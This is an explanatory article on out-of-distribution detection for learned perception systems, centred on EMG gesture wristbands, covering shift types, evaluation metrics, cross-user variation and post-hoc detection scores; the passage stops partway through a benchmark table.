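# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed gesture recognition and other learned perception systems

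## What a deployed recogniser should accept, reject or flag

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that do not come from the same probability distribution as its training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution. Classifiers need this check because they choose their answer from a fixed list. An ordinary animal classifier given a picture of a car will still name an animal, often with high confidence. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, date the field under its present name to 2017, with older roots in novelty detection and open-set recognition, which sorts known classes while rejecting unknown ones.

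Most of the research uses photographs, but the problem arises for any deployed perception system. Developers collect training data from some people, with some devices, in some places, and then other people use the product somewhere else.

### A wristband sold to strangers

A wristband might recognise five hand gestures, including a fist and a pinch, and turn each into a command. Its electrodes measure the electrical activity of the forearm muscles (surface electromyography, or EMG), and its inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation. The maker trained the classifier on recordings of volunteers and now sells the band to people who were not among them.

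The band's software first cuts the continuous signal into windows a fraction of a second long and rescales them using the mean and spread of the training data. A neural network called an encoder summarises each window as a list of numbers, called features. A final layer converts the features into one raw score per gesture, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and serve as class probabilities. Al Haddad, Wang and Mielle (2025), in *UAC*, build a similar smartwatch recogniser and test it on new users.

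OOD detection adds an unfamiliarity score S(x), which rises as the window x looks less like the training data. A simple choice is one minus the largest class probability. The designer sets a threshold λ. The band flags the window if S(x) is at or above λ; otherwise it accepts the window and carries out the command. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of image detectors, uses the same form of the rule. Other papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means the window is familiar, and readers have to check the direction before comparing numbers.

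When the recogniser flags a window, the band could ignore the movement, ask for a repeat, offer to adapt to the wearer or warn about the fit. The right choice depends on why the window looked strange.

### Four kinds of input

The easy case is a known gesture from a familiar user. If one of the volunteers makes a fist with the band on properly, the recogniser should accept it. Even this person makes no gesture for most of the day, so designers often add rest as a class of its own. *EITWatch* (2026), which describes a watch that senses electrical impedance at the wrist, builds a "relax" class from the unlabelled stretches between prompted gestures. It does not claim that the watch can spot gestures in open-ended use. That caution seems right, since a hand resting between prompts in a study poorly represents everyday movements such as tying a shoelace.

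In the second case a buyer makes the same fist. The signal differs, because muscle signals depend on anatomy, skin and electrode placement, but the correct label is still "fist". A band that rejected every new user could not be sold, so it should accept the gesture whenever the classifier reads it correctly. When the classifier misreads it, the band should offer user calibration, in which the wearer performs a few requested gestures and the model adjusts. *Wrist2Finger* (2025) suggests that a brief session with a few standard gestures can personalise a muscle-sensing device, though this is less convenient for the wearer. However, the band cannot directly check whether its reading was correct.

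The band should reject an unknown movement, such as reaching for a cup, because it matches no gesture on the list. It should usually do so silently, since the wearer was not addressing the device. In *Robustness-enhanced Myoelectric Control with GAN-based Open-set Recognition* (2024), a network trained on six gestures reached 97.6% accuracy on them, but only 57.6% when the test also included four untrained gestures. A classifier with no reject option gets every untrained gesture wrong, which alone would lower accuracy from 97.6% to about 58.6% if all ten gestures were equally common. A second network that rejected unknown gestures raised accuracy to 81.2%.

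If an electrode lifts off the skin or the whole band slides round the arm, the band should stop issuing commands and ask the wearer to refit it. Staying silent or asking the wearer to repeat the gesture would be wrong, because the fault will spoil the next gesture too.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Covariate shift and semantic shift are standard terms for some of these cases. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes between training and use, while the probability of each label y given an input x, p(y|x), stays the same. The buyer's fist is a typical example, because it produces new signals but keeps its old label. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes outside the training set, as with the reach for the cup.

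The sliding band fits neither term well. After it moves, an electrode that lay over one muscle lies over another, and a pattern that used to come from a pinch may now come from a fist. p(y|x) has then changed even though no new gesture has appeared. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift as any change in p(y|x), which would include this case, whereas the narrower definition, which requires new classes, would not. The buyer may not be a clear case of covariate shift either, because that term assumes p(y|x) is the same across people. The assumption fails if one person's pinch produces the same signal as another person's fist.

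The boundary between known and unknown classes can also be vague. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class, but if the model has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is only an unusual animal. On the wristband, it is similarly unclear whether a pinch with the middle finger counts as a pinch. Evaluations can go wrong when nobody has written down what each class includes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of scanned documents whose creators never published definitions of its sixteen categories. Later studies used receipts as out-of-distribution examples, although the "budget" category already contained receipts, so the benchmark penalised detectors for correctly accepting them.

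### Conflicting uses of "OOD"

Many image papers reserve "OOD" for unknown classes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) counts an input as in-distribution unless there is semantic shift, because the classifier ought to be able to handle other kinds of shift. Zhang and colleagues add that a person would still call a blurry dog a dog, and that a detector that flags such pictures discards correct answers. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a test setting based on this principle, after finding that earlier benchmarks either omitted altered images of known classes or counted them as OOD.

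Gesture researchers often use "out-of-distribution" for inputs that those image papers want accepted. *EMGBench* (Yang, 2024), a set of muscle-signal benchmarks, includes classifying unseen people's gestures among its out-of-distribution tasks. Al Haddad and colleagues use "OOD" only for changes in the input, such as a new worker on a building site, and not for unseen gestures. Usage varies even among muscle-signal papers. *CPEP* (2025) calls its trained gestures "in-distribution" although every person in the test is new to the model.

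| Input to the wristband | Shift | Desired response | OOD if only unknown classes count? | OOD if any change in the input counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known gesture, familiar user | None | Carry out the command | No | No |
| Known gesture, new user or place | Usually covariate | Carry it out if the reading is reliable; otherwise offer calibration | No | Yes |
| Unknown movement | Semantic | Ignore | Yes | Not covered |
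| Faulty or displaced sensor | Often neither | Stop commands, ask for a refit | No | Yes |

Some of the disagreement is only about terminology. Some gesture papers call a new user OOD and some image papers call the same kind of input in-distribution, but the goal in both is a model that works on that input. Researchers disagree more substantively about what to do when the model fails. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that some researchers want covariate shift flagged because it often causes a large drop in performance. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) take this view of medical images in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They treat a skin photograph with ink marks on it as OOD, though the diagnosis is unchanged, because the marks degrade the classifier's performance and no record attached to the image mentions them. A loose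 electrode poses much the same problem, but a warning about it would count as a mistake if OOD meant only inputs from unknown classes.

Zhang and colleagues' own figures give this side some support. Their standard image classifier is right on 76% of ordinary test photographs from known classes. Adding corrupted, restyled and resampled images of those classes to the test lowers accuracy to 54%. A device that accepts every input with a known label will therefore act on many wrong answers.

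### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags an input it should accept, and makes a miss when it accepts an input it should flag. The following invented scores show how both errors depend on the threshold and on the definition of which inputs should be flagged.

| Group | Unfamiliarity scores |
|---|---|
| Known gestures, familiar user | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
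| Unknown movements | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Known gestures, new user | 0.45, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |

For the first two groups, a detector with a threshold of 0.50 flags one of the five known gestures (score 0.70), a false-alarm rate of 20%, and accepts one of the four unknown movements (score 0.35), a miss rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but increases the miss rate to 50%.

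AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a known gesture and an unknown movement, and the unknown movement scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

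When a new user is added, the detector's measured performance depends on which inputs it ought to flag, even though its scores stay the same. If new users count as OOD, the detector looks excellent, because their gestures score higher than the familiar user's in 18 of 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.90. If only unknown movements count as OOD, the detector should accept the new user's known gestures, but at the 0.50 threshold it wrongly flags three of the four. It also separates unknown movements from those gestures no better than chance, with the unknown movement scoring higher in 8 of 16 pairs.

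Yang and colleagues found the same reversal on real data. They assembled 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection, choosing images that differed in class but little in style. They ran nine detectors on 13 networks. ViM, a detector that combines features with logits, reached an AUROC of 79.8% at separating the unknown classes from ordinary photographs of known ones. When sketches of known classes replaced the ordinary photographs, ViM's AUROC fell to 31.8%, and all nine detectors fell below 50%. In about two pairs out of three, ViM gave the sketch of a familiar object a higher unfamiliarity score than the photograph of an unfamiliar one. Someone who wants unusual images flagged would count this behaviour as a success.

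Under a third definition, the detector should flag every input the classifier gets wrong, and every input from an unknown class counts as wrong. On the same sketches and unknown photographs, this definition raises the AUROC of a detector that uses only the largest class probability from 46.4% to 76.8%. These experiments used images, and muscle signals may behave differently, but an AUROC from any field means little unless the reader knows which inputs counted as OOD.

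FPR95, another common figure, is also easy to misread. It usually means the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. That is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, and lower is better. Some works, including *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), instead use it for the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without saying so. In the small example, which has so few scores that 95% has to mean all of them, the usual definition gives 50% for familiar gestures against unknown movements and the other gives 40%.

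### Unfamiliar inputs, changed streams and rising error

Comparing an unfamiliarity score with a threshold tests only whether an input is unfamiliar. The band can do this within a fraction of a second, and the result suits decisions about a single command.

A stream of inputs can change detectably even when no single window is strange enough to flag. Suppose the median score for familiar users is well below the flagging threshold. A new wearer makes 200 separate gestures, and 130 of them score above that median. None may reach the threshold, but if the gestures are independent, 130 is more than four standard deviations above the 100 expected if nothing had changed.

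Neither finding shows that the error rate has risen. The new wearer's signals may be unusual even though the band issues every command correctly. A buyer's pinch may also resemble the volunteers' fists so closely that the band issues the wrong command with a low unfamiliarity score. To measure errors, the maker needs either some correct labels, such as those collected when the band prompts the wearer to make a particular gesture, or assumptions that link the scores to mistakes.

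Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a safety monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, and warn that very good OOD results can make a system seem safer than it is. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three monitors in a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One tests whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, another whether the image departs from the training data, and the third whether the model's behaviour points to a failure. On the wristband, the first monitor could be a simple electrode-contact test. It would detect a lifted electrode without any learned score, but would miss a band that has slid round the arm with every electrode still touching skin.

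## How sensor signals differ between people, sessions and places

The signal for a given gesture changes with the wearer, the session and the surroundings. Developers can reduce the effect of these changes by training on many more people, and the number of people in the training data largely determines whether a detector flags a new user's signals as out-of-distribution.

### Why the same gesture gives different signals

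Some nerve cells in the spinal cord each drive a group of muscle fibres. When such a cell fires, a brief electrical pulse called a motor unit action potential runs along its fibres. An electrode on the skin records the sum of many such pulses after they have spread through fat and skin. People differ in where their muscles lie and in how much tissue covers them, so the signal from making a fist differs in strength and pattern from person to person.

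Small shifts in electrode position also change the signal. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a Meta wristband with sixteen sensing channels. Neighbouring channels sit 10.6 to 15 mm apart, depending on band size, while muscle signals on the forearm vary over roughly 5 to 10 mm. Turning the band by one channel can therefore put every electrode over a different patch of muscle. To allow for this, two of Meta's models process the signal as recorded and again with the channels shifted one place each way, then average the results.

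Signals also change between sessions (a session is one continuous wearing of the device). Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, list slight electrode movements, drier or wetter skin and a different elbow position among the causes. Posture can also change which muscles are active. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReactEMG Stroke*, note that holding the forearm above a table, rather than resting it on one, engages additional muscles.

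Habits differ too. People who tried to write with Meta's band tended at first to form each letter slowly and deliberately, and the recogniser did not always respond. Supervisors coached about 80% of them to write faster and more smoothly.

Motion sensors avoid some of these problems but have others. An accelerometer at rest registers gravity, so turning the band a quarter of the way round the wrist moves that reading from one axis to another. Someone who traces the same path in half the time produces four times the acceleration. Walking or riding in a car adds motion unrelated to the gesture.

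A radar sensor measures how far away the hand is and how fast it moves towards or away from the sensor. A swipe straight at the sensor registers at its full speed, but the same swipe at 60 degrees to that direction registers at half. A hand twice as far away returns about a sixteenth of the power. Walls and furniture add reflections, so moving to another room changes the signal even for the same user.

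A camera image of a hand varies with lighting, viewpoint, skin tone, clothing and background. A camera gets no usable image of a hand in a pocket or behind the back, but a muscle sensor still works there.

### Personal models fail on other people

Kaifosh and Reardon compared muscle signals from 20 people who each wore the band in five sessions. Examples of the same gesture were fairly similar within a session, less similar across one person's sessions, and least similar across people. The distances between examples of the same gesture from different sessions and people overlapped heavily with the distances between different gestures. If a detector measured the distance to stored examples of a few volunteers' fists, a new person's fist could therefore be about as far away as a different gesture.

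They then trained a separate small network for each of 100 people to recognise nine events: a press and a release with each of two fingers, a thumb tap and four thumb swipes. They trained each network on two, three or four of that person's sessions, tested it on a held-out session, and measured the share of prompted gestures it failed to detect correctly.

Training on more sessions from the same person lowered this error substantially, but helped only slightly when the network was tested on somebody else. For 98% of the participants, the network trained on their own data performed better than all 99 networks trained on other participants' data.

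Kaifosh and Reardon mapped how well each person's network transferred to each other person and saw no obvious clusters. They found no one whose network worked well for everyone else, or who did well with everyone else's networks. A two-dimensional map is a weak test for clusters, but the result gave them little reason to sort people into a few physical types and train one model for each.

### Training on thousands of people

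They instead trained one generic model per task, using recordings from 162 people for wrist movement, 4,900 for the nine gesture events and 6,627 for handwriting. They tested each model on held-out users, meaning people whose data played no part in training or tuning it. As the number of training participants grew, the error on these users fell along a curve of the form

error = e + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

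N is the number of training participants in hundreds, and D is the number of model parameters in millions. The constant e is the error that would remain with unlimited participants and parameters, if the curve continued to hold.

| Task | Fitted curve | Error with fewest people | Error with most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist speed, degrees per second | 0.0 + 10.3N^(−0.04) + 0.02D^(−0.7) | 11.0 (20 people) | 10.2 (130 people) |
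| Nine gesture events | 3.5 + 11.4N^(−0.34) + 1.8D^(−0.17) | 20.4% (40 people) | 7.9% (4,800 people) |
| Handwritten characters | 2.1 + 26.1N^(−0.36) + 3.6D^(−4.04) | 45.1% (25 people) | 7.9% (6,527 people) |

The errors in the last two columns are calculated from the formulas, using the largest model for each task. Doubling the number of people removes about 21% of the part of the gesture error that depends on N, but less than 3% of the same part of the wrist error. The wrist curve has a floor of zero, but its exponent is so small that halving the error would take about 33 million times as many people.

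The largest models exceeded 90% accuracy on held-out users for both gestures and handwriting. The gesture figure leaves out prompts after which the model detected nothing, partly because participants sometimes failed to perform the gesture. It therefore measures how often the model confused one gesture with another but doesn't count missed gestures, which a wearer would also notice.

Kaifosh and Reardon also ran closed-loop tests, in which people see the model's output and can adjust their movements. None of the participants had meaningful experience of controlling the task with muscle signals. Every one of them completed every trial, although more slowly than with ordinary devices:

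- Seventeen people moved a cursor by bending the wrist. They took a median of 1.51 seconds to reach a target, against 0.68 seconds with a laptop trackpad.
- Twenty-four people used finger and thumb gestures to steer a character round a grid. They completed 0.88 gestures per second, while a different group with a game controller managed 1.45. Depending on the gesture, 89% to 95% of the model's detections matched the expected action. Some of the mismatches were the users' own mistakes, which also occurred with the controller.
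- Twenty people wrote at 20.9 words per minute. Another group, writing on a surface with a finger and no recogniser, reached 25.1.

The participants had more help than a buyer with only printed instructions would get. Supervisors coached 20% to 25% of the participants in the wrist and gesture tests during practice, and gave some people in the gesture and handwriting tests further help when they got stuck. Before the gesture test, staff checked that every gesture worked for every participant and found no prohibitive problems. The wrist task began with a short calibration of each person's range of movement, which 3 of the 17 had to repeat. The models needed no labelled gestures from new users, but the tests do not show how many buyers would succeed without supervision.

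### How many people are enough?

A public dataset recorded with cheaper hardware gives similar results. EMG-EPN612 contains recordings from 612 people who wore the Myo, a discontinued eight-channel armband. *Big data in myoelectric control* (2024) trained a recurrent network, which reads a signal step by step, on half of these people and tested it on the other 306. The network distinguished five movements and rest with 93.0% accuracy. Models trained for one person reached about 98%, but each needed about 12.5 minutes of recording from that person.

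Accuracy rose with the number of training users. It was 75.7% with 13 people, about as many as in some earlier studies. It passed 90% at 150 people and 92% at 250, and was still rising slowly at 300.

Some users' results were far below the average. For the user with the lowest accuracy, the generic network was right only 43.9% of the time. Adjusting its final layers with one labelled example of each gesture raised the lowest score among users to 59.5%, and ten examples raised it to 78.6%. Accuracy was also significantly lower for women, who made up about a third of the dataset, and for left-handed people, who made up 4%. The experiment cannot show whether accuracy was lower for these groups because the network was trained on too few of them or for some other reason.

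Studies with fewer people and more gestures show how badly a model can do on someone it wasn't trained on. In *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) trained on all but one person in a dataset and tested on the person left out. They repeated this for every person in three datasets, each with 50 or more classes. They report macro-F1, which combines missed and mistaken detections for each gesture and averages the results over all gestures. A perfect score is 1.

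| Dataset | People | Electrodes | No examples from the new user | One labelled repetition | Three labelled repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NinaPro DB1 | 27 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.524 | 0.827 |
| NinaPro DB2 | 40 | 12 | 0.196 | 0.785 | 0.965 |
| NinaPro DB5 | 10 | 16 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.586 |

The low scores without calibration are partly due to the much larger number of gestures, so they are not directly comparable with the 93.0% on six gestures. Once the new user had supplied three repetitions, the number of training users mattered little. In a separate test on five people from DB2, the score was 0.971 after training on 39 others and 0.959 after training on nine, but the network failed to learn with only five training users.

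The encoder in this study is "montage-agnostic", meaning that it accepts different electrode layouts. It processes each electrode with the same weights and adds a code for its position on the forearm, so the number of electrodes can vary. Odeyemi and Zhang trained a separate gesture model on each dataset, so their results show that one design suits several layouts but do not show how much accuracy a trained model loses on a different layout, which the maker of a redesigned band would need to know.

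### The same person on another day

In their study of repeated sessions, Odeyemi and Zhang used the same encoder on ten people who each performed seven grasps, plus rest, on two different days. They trained it on the first day's recordings. It scored 0.978 on repetitions held back from that day, but 0.688 on the second day. A simpler classifier of a kind commonly used in clinics, fitted to each person separately, fell from 0.861 to 0.540. The encoder's second-day scores ranged from 0.446 for one person to 0.907 for another, so the average is a poor guide to how well it will work for a given wearer.

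They then tried to recover the loss without asking for any labels. The most reliable method, feature alignment, assumes that a new session mainly shifts and stretches the encoder's features. It rescales each feature z from the second day to the first day's mean μ₁ and spread σ₁:

z′ = μ₁ + σ₁(z − μ₂)/σ₂

where μ₂ and σ₂ are the mean and spread on the second day. The final layer of the classifier stays as it was.

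| Label-free method | Score before | Score after | People who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | 0.688 | 0.717 | 10 of 10 |
| Alignment, also matched by gesture, plus self-training | 0.691 | 0.713 | 9 of 10 |
| Making the model more confident, with a safeguard against choosing one class | 0.680 | 0.696 | 8 of 10 |
| Re-estimating one normalisation layer | 0.693 | 0.686 | 5 of 10 |
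| Training on the model's own confident answers | 0.688 | 0.675 | 2 of 10 |
| Re-estimating the normalisation layers that process each electrode | 0.676 | 0.034 | 0 of 10 |

Feature alignment raised everyone's score, but recovered only 0.029 of the 0.290 lost, about a tenth. Using labels helped about as little. In a separate run, one labelled repetition raised the score from 0.710 to 0.738, and three repetitions gave no further gain. The last method in the table made the model give nearly every input the same label, so a device that adapts itself after an alarm could turn a moderate problem into a complete failure.

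A change of day does not always lower accuracy so much. *Big data in myoelectric control* also tested its network, trained on 306 people, on 14 new people who returned one to seven days after their first session. Accuracy was about 93% on the first day and nearly 3 percentage points higher on the second. Most changes of arm position had little effect, but deliberately slow gestures lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Accuracy probably held up across days because the 306 people had worn the armband in many slightly different positions. The comparison between the two studies is not controlled, because they used different devices and gestures, and seven grasps may be harder to tell apart than a fist and an open hand.

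### Users outside the training population

Even a large training group may leave out whole kinds of user. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReactEMG*, built a model that labels every instant of the signal instead of waiting for a gesture to end. They trained it to fill in hidden stretches of the signal and its labels. For their later stroke study, Wang and colleagues started from a version trained on more than 650 able-bodied people and tested it on three people with long-term weakness after a stroke, who tried to open, close or relax the affected hand.

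After a stroke, weak muscles give small, noisy signals. The muscles that close the hand may also contract when the person tries to open it. As with a displaced band, a signal labelled "close" in the training data can then occur when the person is trying to open the hand.

Without adaptation, the model labelled 60% of instants correctly. A model that always predicted "relax" would have scored about 53%, because the test sequences alternated 5-second rests with 6-second attempts and began and ended with a rest. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted how often the model detected a change of intention promptly and then made no errors until the next change. It did this for only 13% of changes.

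Fine-tuning on four short sets of labelled recordings from each patient raised the two figures to 78% and 61%. A model trained only on the patient's own recordings reached 69% and 42%, so the able-bodied data helped. The test recordings included a raised arm and an armband turned by about 15 degrees, but the published averages combine all the conditions, so they don't show the effect of each. With only three patients, the results show that such a failure can happen, but not how common it is.

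### What a detector needs to find

Suppose a maker records n volunteers, and the next buyer is drawn at random from the same population. The chance that the buyer exceeds all n volunteers on a given measurement, such as average signal strength on one channel, is 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. With ten volunteers, that is about 9%. If sixteen channels varied independently, 78% of buyers would exceed all ten volunteers on at least one channel. Real channels vary together, which lowers the figure, but a detector built on ten people would still flag many ordinary buyers as unusual. With 4,800 volunteers, the sixteen-channel figure falls to about 0.3%.

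When the training group is small, an alarm may mean little more than that the wearer is new. With thousands of people in training, most new users are typical of the population sampled, and the detector should look for unusual wearers, sessions or conditions, such as a person whose muscles work differently after a stroke or an armband worn the wrong way round. *Big data in myoelectric control* recruited 15 people for its second dataset but excluded one after finding that the armband had faced the wrong way, a mistake that no researcher would be there to spot in a product.

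None of these studies tested whether an unfamiliarity score could identify the people for whom the recogniser failed. Finding them would be useful because training on their own data could help. In Meta's handwriting task, 20 minutes of labelled data from a new user improved median performance by 16%, even when the model had already been trained on 6,400 people, and the users with the highest error rates tended to gain most.

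Training on many people may also make unusual wearers harder to detect. Kaifosh and Reardon found that deeper layers of their gesture network separated the gestures more clearly, and that the wearer's identity and the band's position generally accounted for less of the variation in those layers. This helps recognition, but a detector that uses only the deepest features may receive little information about an unusual wearer or a displaced band. Earlier layers or the raw signal might work better for detecting these cases.

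Training on more people does not solve the problem of unknown movements either. *Big data in myoelectric control* tested its network on four gestures that were not in its training data: a finger snap, a thumbs-up, a pointing finger and a finger gun. The network assigned 85% of these movements to a known class with at least 99.9% confidence. Even a confidence threshold of 99.99% rejected only 23% of them, and it also rejected 4.4% of the known gestures. About a third of Meta's gesture recordings were of other activity, such as finger snaps and typing, so that the model could learn to ignore it.

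## Scores computed from a trained classifier's outputs and features

The simplest unfamiliarity scores need no extra training. They are called post-hoc scores because they use the features from a finished classifier's encoder and the logits from its final layer, which it already computes for each input. In the table below, zₖ is the logit for class k, pₖ is its softmax probability and h is the list of features. Some signs differ from those in the original papers so that a higher score always means a less familiar input.

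| Score | Formula for S(x) | What the device must store besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max pₖ | Nothing |
| Maximum logit | −max zₖ | Nothing |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zₖ) | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Smallest value over classes of (h − μₖ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μₖ) | The average features μₖ of each class and one covariance matrix C |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from h to its m-th closest training example | The features of many training examples |
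| ViM | α × (length of residual) − log Σ exp(zₖ) | The main directions of the training features and the constant α |

### Softmax, maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A movement unlike any trained gesture should produce similar logits for several gestures, which lowers the largest probability. But networks often assign a high probability anyway, as the Myo armband network did when it gave most untrained gestures a known label with near-certainty.

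Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a band that knows three gestures computes the logits (6, 1, 0) for one window and (3, −2, −3) for another. Every logit is 3 lower in the second window, but the largest probability is the same:

e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) = e³/(e³ + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.991

The maximum logit, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, separates the two windows, since it is 6 for one and 3 for the other. So does energy, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It uses the log-sum-exp of the logits:

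log(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) = 6.01

log(e³ + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 3.01

With the minus sign, the energies are −6.01 and −3.01. An energy threshold of −4 would flag only the second window, but any softmax threshold would flag both or neither.

Energy and maximum logit usually give similar results, because the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. This bound is 1.1 for three gestures and 6.9 for 1,000 image classes. The two scores can disagree about ambiguous inputs. For example, the logits (3, 3, 3) have a log-sum-exp of 4.10, while (4, −2, −2) have 4.00. Energy therefore ranks a window split evenly between three gestures as slightly more familiar than one with a clear answer, whereas softmax and maximum logit rank the clear one as more familiar.

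A new wearer's fist can raise all three scores. If the signal lies partway between the volunteers' fists and their pinches, the logits for the two gestures move closer together. With logits of (4, 3, 0), the classifier still correctly picks fist, but with a probability of only 0.72. Someone with weak muscle signals might instead get lower logits for every gesture. The window with logits (3, −2, −3) could be that person's fist. In that case the classifier would be correct and highly confident, but the energy score would still flag the window.

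Standard training does little to determine the overall level of the logits, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. This may help explain why the energy score works much better on some networks than on others. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on several networks trained on ImageNet. Its AUROC was 84.0% with the older, widely used ResNet-50 but 59.4% with the newer, more accurate ConvNeXt-B.

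### Distances between features

The final layer of a wristband's gesture classifier might turn 64 features into five logits. Some changes in the features have no effect on the logits, so a score that uses the features directly can detect differences that softmax and energy scores miss.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much the training data varies in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 around the average fist at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

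2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1

0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the average and (0, 2) is four. If the second feature depends on where the wearer's muscles lie, and all the volunteers had similar forearms, a buyer with slightly different anatomy could get the score of 16 for a readable fist. Recruiting more varied volunteers would help. If it raised the second feature's variance from 0.25 to 1, the score would fall to 4.

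For five gestures and 64 features, the Mahalanobis method stores only about 4,400 numbers. Its weakness is that it assumes every class spreads around its average in the same elliptical shape. Directions with very small variance can also dominate the result. *RankOOD* (2025) reports a comparison on 200 ImageNet classes in which plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 61.9% for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 74.7% for less similar classes. Softmax reached 83.3% and 90.1%.

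Two changes make the distance more reliable. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance between the input and the training data as a whole, so features that are unusual for every class count for less. Mahalanobis++ scales each feature vector to length one before computing the distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that this scaling improved the result in 93% of their comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

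Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of a class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale the features to length one and measure the distance to, say, the tenth-closest training example. Using the tenth rather than the closest stops a single odd recording from making a strange input look familiar. The method uses more memory and time. Storing 64 features for each of 100,000 windows takes about 26 megabytes, and a simple search computes 100,000 distances for every new window.

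Meta's recordings suggest that a new wearer's fists may lie as far from the stored examples of fists as a different gesture does. A threshold strict enough to catch unknown movements could therefore also reject valid gestures from many buyers. Scaling the features may remove some differences in signal strength, but not differences in pattern.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines features with logits. It first finds the main directions in which the training features vary. The residual is the part of an input's features that lies outside those directions. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant, α, to put it on a similar scale to the logits, then adds the energy. In the two-feature example, suppose the first feature is the only main direction. The residual then has length 0 for (2, 0) and 2 for (0, 2). If α is 1 and both inputs have a log-sum-exp of 6.01, their ViM scores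 are −6.01 and −4.01.

ViM can raise a false alarm when a buyer's anatomy produces a large residual that has no effect on the logits. It can also miss an unknown gesture that combines the volunteers' usual muscle patterns in a new way, because the residual may be small. Both errors depend on how many directions the designer chooses to count as main ones.

Softmax and nearest-neighbour distance differ most on known inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, each trained with a different recipe. Softmax separated unknown images from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known ones with only 67.7%. The figures for nearest-neighbour distance were 89.1% and 84.0%. On a wristband, softmax would therefore be more likely than nearest-neighbour distance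 to flag a new wearer's misread fist along with the unknown movements. That helps if the band offers calibration after an alarm, but if it silently ignores flagged inputs, the wearer gets no explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither uncertainty nor feature distance is the same as being out-of-distribution.

### Rankings change with the data and the network

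OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, lets researchers compare these scores on the same networks. Its "near" unknown classes resemble the known classes more closely than its "far" ones do. CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet-200 uses 200 of the classes in ImageNet-1K. The energy figures below come from Guglielmo and Masana's *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), and the rest come from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues.

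| Score | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.3 / 77.8 | **83.3** / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | **81.1** / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
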